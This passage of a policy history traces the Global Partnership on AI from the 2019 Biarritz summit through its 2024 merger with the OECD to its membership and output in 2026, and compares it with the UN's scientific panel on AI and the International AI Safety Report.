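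The United States may not have had to fight very hard to keep the Partnership out of policymaking. Wyckoff recalls that some large European countries also insisted from the outset that governments should make AI policy in places such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that the Partnership should only help put it into practice. Kratsios has remained hostile to stronger international bodies. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as reported in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

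The link with the OECD dealt with the other complaint, which the Americans were describing slightly differently by May 2020. Parker had said the group would duplicate the OECD's work, whereas Bloomberg reported a fear that it would conflict with the OECD's framework. Duplication wastes money, but a conflict would have left governments with two sets of principles to follow. That was a real possibility in May 2019, when the sponsors had drafted ten shared values of their own. The Partnership would instead ask its members to follow the OECD principles, which the United States had already signed. Wyckoff credits the Americans with suggesting this and says they supported having the OECD as host.

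### How others explained the decision

Observers at the time gave China even more weight than Kratsios did. In Rijksoverheid's *G7 science ministers pledge to launch 'Global AI Partnership'*, an article from a Dutch government mailing, Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, found the news "a bit surprising on the basis of earlier discussions". He thought China's rapid progress in AI had convinced the Americans that it was "better to partner than play on its own". Kratsios had talked about how China used AI and what standards it promoted. Quirion added the idea that the United States was worried about losing its lead, and TNW made a similar guess.

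In the same article, Sarah Box, a counsellor at the OECD, said that AI was "such a busy space" and that countries needed time to become comfortable with the idea. This more mundane explanation fits the negotiations rather well, and would account for Japan's hesitation as well as the American objections.

Kratsios was worried about China's influence at the United Nations. Global Government Forum, in *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), suggested that Washington feared China would gain too much influence in the Partnership if the United States stayed away. This is probably a misunderstanding, since China was not among the countries negotiating the Partnership.

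In 2024, Wyckoff thought that the United States had joined partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The first motive fits what Kratsios said about the negotiations. Kratsios used weaker language than "isolate" in public, although his talk of limiting Chinese companies abroad comes close.

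## The Global Partnership on AI after Biarritz, 2019 to 2026

Canada and France went ahead without waiting for the United States. On 6 September 2019, eleven days after the summit ended, Bains and Nadine Girault, Quebec's minister of international relations, announced a centre of expertise in Montréal to support the Partnership's work. The federal government promised up to C$10 million over five years, according to Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019). Quebec had already granted C$5 million to Montréal International, which promotes the city abroad, to create or attract an international AI organisation.

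Canadian officials said in the same news release that the Partnership was the International Panel on AI under a new name. They wrote only that the G7 leaders had recently discussed it, a more modest description than the one Pailhès gave the French parliament three weeks later.

The centre was also to do purely Canadian work, analysing how the country could better commercialise and adopt AI and supporting the federal government's AI advisory council. Quebec would get a special role within Canada's delegation to the Partnership. These terms are understandable, since the two governments were spending their own money, but other members could hardly see the centre as neutral.

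### The Paris forum of October 2019

The Global Forum on AI for Humanity took place in Paris from 28 to 30 October. Its co-organiser, the roboticist Malik Ghallab, gave an interview to CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of France's national research centre (*Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*). He said the forum's recommendations would serve as the first agenda for the Partnership's working groups, and he expected almost 450 participants from 24 countries, most of them academics. About 400 came, according to a newsletter from the French national AI research programme (Programme National de Recherche en IA, 2019).

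Participants attended five workshops and eight plenary sessions. Three of the subjects (responsibility, data governance and the future of work) matched working groups that the negotiators were planning. The fourth planned group would deal with innovation and commercialisation. Delegating decisions to machines and respect for human values were also on the programme, but neither got its own working group.

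In his speech on 30 October, Macron announced the French centre of expertise, which Inria, the national computer science institute, would run. Science|Business quoted him as saying that the Partnership's goal was "to foster debate and hopefully reach a consensus on key issues". This differed from his promise a year earlier of an equivalent of the IPCC, because the IPCC does not exist to foster debate. He also refused to leave the subject to companies or to "some governments that don't share our common values", whereas the IPCC does not select its members by their values.

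When the interviewer asked whether the Partnership would work like the IPCC, Ghallab replied that the IPCC had inspired it but that it should work differently. Under the plan he described at that stage, countries would send representatives to a council, and experts and governments would share a steering committee. The Partnership would also have working groups, yearly plenary meetings and a permanent secretariat supported by an organisation such as the OECD.

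The shared steering committee, already in the May 2019 plans, is a real difference from the IPCC. Ghallab did not explain who would review the experts' findings or whether governments would approve them.

Choosing the OECD was a compromise for the sponsors, Canada and France. Wyckoff, writing for Brookings, recalls that they welcomed its legal and administrative convenience but had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. They gave the OECD the secretariat and kept the work of supporting the expert groups in Montréal and Paris.

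### The launch on 15 June 2020

The Partnership started with 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They included the two sponsors and all seven parties that had shown interest in May 2019. Of the four guests that had adopted the Biarritz Strategy, Australia and India were founders, but Chile and South Africa were not.

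The *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) committed GPAI's founders to supporting the "responsible and human-centric development and use of AI", restoring the phrase missing from the Biarritz text. It referred to the OECD AI Recommendation for their shared values.

The founders confirmed the four working groups and asked the experts to look first at how AI could help with COVID-19. The two centres would give the groups administrative and research support and plan a yearly plenary of experts, starting in Canada that December. The OECD (2020) announced on the day of the launch that it would be a permanent observer on the Council and the Steering Committee, and that its experts would join the working groups.

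The Partnership's task had changed more than its structure had. Under the 2018 mandate, the panel would have written reports and assessments for its members. In 2020 the founders wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" by supporting research and "applied activities", and described the working groups' output as "practical projects". They did not mention assessing the state of knowledge or repeat the May 2019 pledge to consider and advance the experts' conclusions.

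An assessment shows governments what researchers agree on and where they still disagree. A project may produce a tool, a pilot or a case study. These can be very useful, but they seldom settle disputes about the evidence. Projects also met the American condition that the body not make policy. The OECD would handle policy, and the Partnership would supply it with scientific and technical work.

### Why the Partnership struggled

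According to Wyckoff's account for Brookings, the division of labour caused trouble almost immediately. The centres in Montréal and Paris oversaw the working groups and convened the experts, so two countries organised all the substantive work. Institutions elsewhere, including the OECD, had no clear way to contribute. Other member governments concluded that Canada and France controlled the Partnership, and felt no ownership of it.

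Those governments could not easily gain more influence by contributing money, because both centres were national. A government can fund an international organisation without much difficulty, but Wyckoff says that giving money to another government is nearly impossible. To attract members, the Partnership's promoters had also let countries expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. As a result, the budget was uncertain, staff left frequently and the early momentum faded.

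Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Canada and Quebec provided C$3 million a year for Montréal, or about US$2.3 million at the time. France was also setting up its own centre, but neither country's spending gave the other members a stake in the work.

Governments and experts also had different understandings of the experts' role. Many experts joined believing they would recommend policies and take part in international policymaking. France had given them some reason to think so by saying at the 2019 summit that the body would have a long-term role in proposing guidelines for AI. Governments wanted practical tools for carrying out policies they had agreed elsewhere. The terms on which the United States, the largest AI power, joined in 2020 strengthened the governments' view and removed much of what had attracted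 the experts. Wyckoff describes the results as frustration and "a dearth of useful outputs".

Meanwhile, the OECD's own network of experts was producing material that governments could use, including a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and work on tracking AI incidents. Experts who wanted to see results were drawn to the OECD, so the Partnership had to compete for their time with the organisation that hosted its secretariat.

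Wyckoff was praising work he had directed, and he may understate what the Partnership's experts achieved. His diagnosis is still fairly convincing, because the changes governments made in 2024 correspond closely to the faults he describes.

### The merger with the OECD's AI work

Countries continued to join despite these problems. By 2024 the Partnership had 29 members, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Wyckoff considers this growth the Partnership's clearest success. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* counts the European Union among the 29, but the OECD's later totals exclude it. The table gives the figures on the same basis.

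| Date | Countries, without the EU | Who had joined since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 14 | The founders |
| Before the merger in July 2024 | 28 | 14 countries, one by one or in small groups |
| After the merger | 44 | The 16 OECD members still outside |
| February 2026 | 46 | Malta and Saudi Arabia |

The merger came at a summit that India chaired in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. The OECD (2024) announced that its members and the Partnership would form an "integrated partnership" under the GPAI name. Membership rose from 28 countries to 44 because the merger brought in OECD members, so the increase is not evidence of a surge of new interest. Chile, for example, joined because it belonged to the OECD. South Africa, which had also adopted the Biarritz Strategy, is still not a member.

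Members now take part on an equal footing, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. A plenary meets twice a year to approve the work programme, endorse policy papers and admit new countries by consensus. A council of ministers and senior representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community sits above the plenary. Tokyo has a centre, as do Montréal and Paris, and the expert community numbers more than 500.

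New members must pay €20,000 a year. Even if all 46 countries paid that amount, the total would be less than €1 million, so the Partnership must rely on the OECD's budget, which combines regular dues with voluntary contributions for particular projects.

The merger also gave the experts a route into policymaking. The new arrangement includes the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, a committee of government officials through which the experts' work can feed into OECD recommendations. In return, the Partnership gave up what remained of the sponsors' plan for an independent institution. Companies and civil society can speak in the plenary as observers, but only governments make decisions there.

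### Members and output in 2025 and 2026

After the merger, ministers first met in Belgrade in December 2024. In their declaration (GPAI, 2024), they reaffirmed individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights as their core values. This declaration is the latest of the four listed in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations*. The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The ministers from Singapore and South Korea who chaired it issued a summary in their own names, which does not require every member to agree on the wording.

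In that summary, the co-chairs welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia and called their joining evidence of growing interest (GPAI, 2026). They referred to "shared values" without mentioning democracy or human rights. To join, a country must adhere to the OECD AI Recommendation, which includes democratic values, and show that it promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights". Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so its admission is hard to reconcile with the Partnership's stated values, or with Kratsios's hope in 2020 of uniting democracies against authoritarian uses of AI.

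The United States is also still a member, although its policy has changed since 2020. In February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. That September, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Trump has also ordered withdrawals from several international bodies.

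The United States has little reason to leave the Partnership, which makes no binding rules and does not include China. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, said in June 2026 that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, as reported in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*.

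Much of the Partnership's current output is hard to tell apart from the OECD's. The co-chairs' list for 2026 includes a database of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and a study of AI in agriculture. The Partnership also works on the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, through which companies report how they follow a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. The three centres run pilots and competitions, and organise discussions with young people.

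In September 2026, the OECD published *Agentic AI in organisations* in its own series and labelled it as GPAI work. The paper draws on interviews with organisations in several regions and sectors about how they develop, use and govern AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out tasks with some autonomy. The interviews add new evidence on a practical subject, which an IPCC-style panel would not do.

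### Who does the panel's job now?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closest to what Macron promised in 2018. The General Assembly approved it by consensus in August 2025, and its 40 members come from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. They refused to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The panel's task is therefore narrower than that of the IPAI, which was also meant to guide the adoption of AI. The panel has a broader political base, since all UN countries, including China, had a say in creating it. Unlike the 2018 mandate, the panel's name mentions independence, but CSIS noted that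 governments disagreed about how much influence states should have over the panel. Jason Tucker and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the first report did not establish the panel's independence.

The International AI Safety Report has a narrower subject, the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and Bengio chairs this project too. About 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominate an advisory panel, but the researchers who write the report decide what goes into it. This makes them more independent than the IPAI's experts would have been, since the IPAI was to write its reports at the request of members. They assess existing research, as the IPAI might have done. Tanner and colleagues summarise a policy discussion in which participants saw this report and the UN panel's report as converging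 on issues such as jobs, biosecurity and weak safeguards before AI systems are released. Because Bengio has a leading role in both, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

It remains unclear whether governments want a stronger institution than either body. On the day the GPAI Council met in New Delhi, Kratsios rejected global AI governance there and accused forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of spreading fear, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. Four months later France chaired the G7 again, at Évian, where Macron called for international regulation, as reported in Ghana News Agency's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). Over lunch with the leaders, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a forum for cooperation among nations that would set testing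 standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", Newsday (2026) reported. The 2018 mandate had included similar assessments, though it did not promise impartiality, and it did not cover setting standards. Industry experts were to be members under the mandate, but Altman did not propose membership for companies. An American order that had just cut off foreigners from Anthropic's newest models overshadowed the discussion. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, but Tanner and colleagues list no new AI forum among the results.
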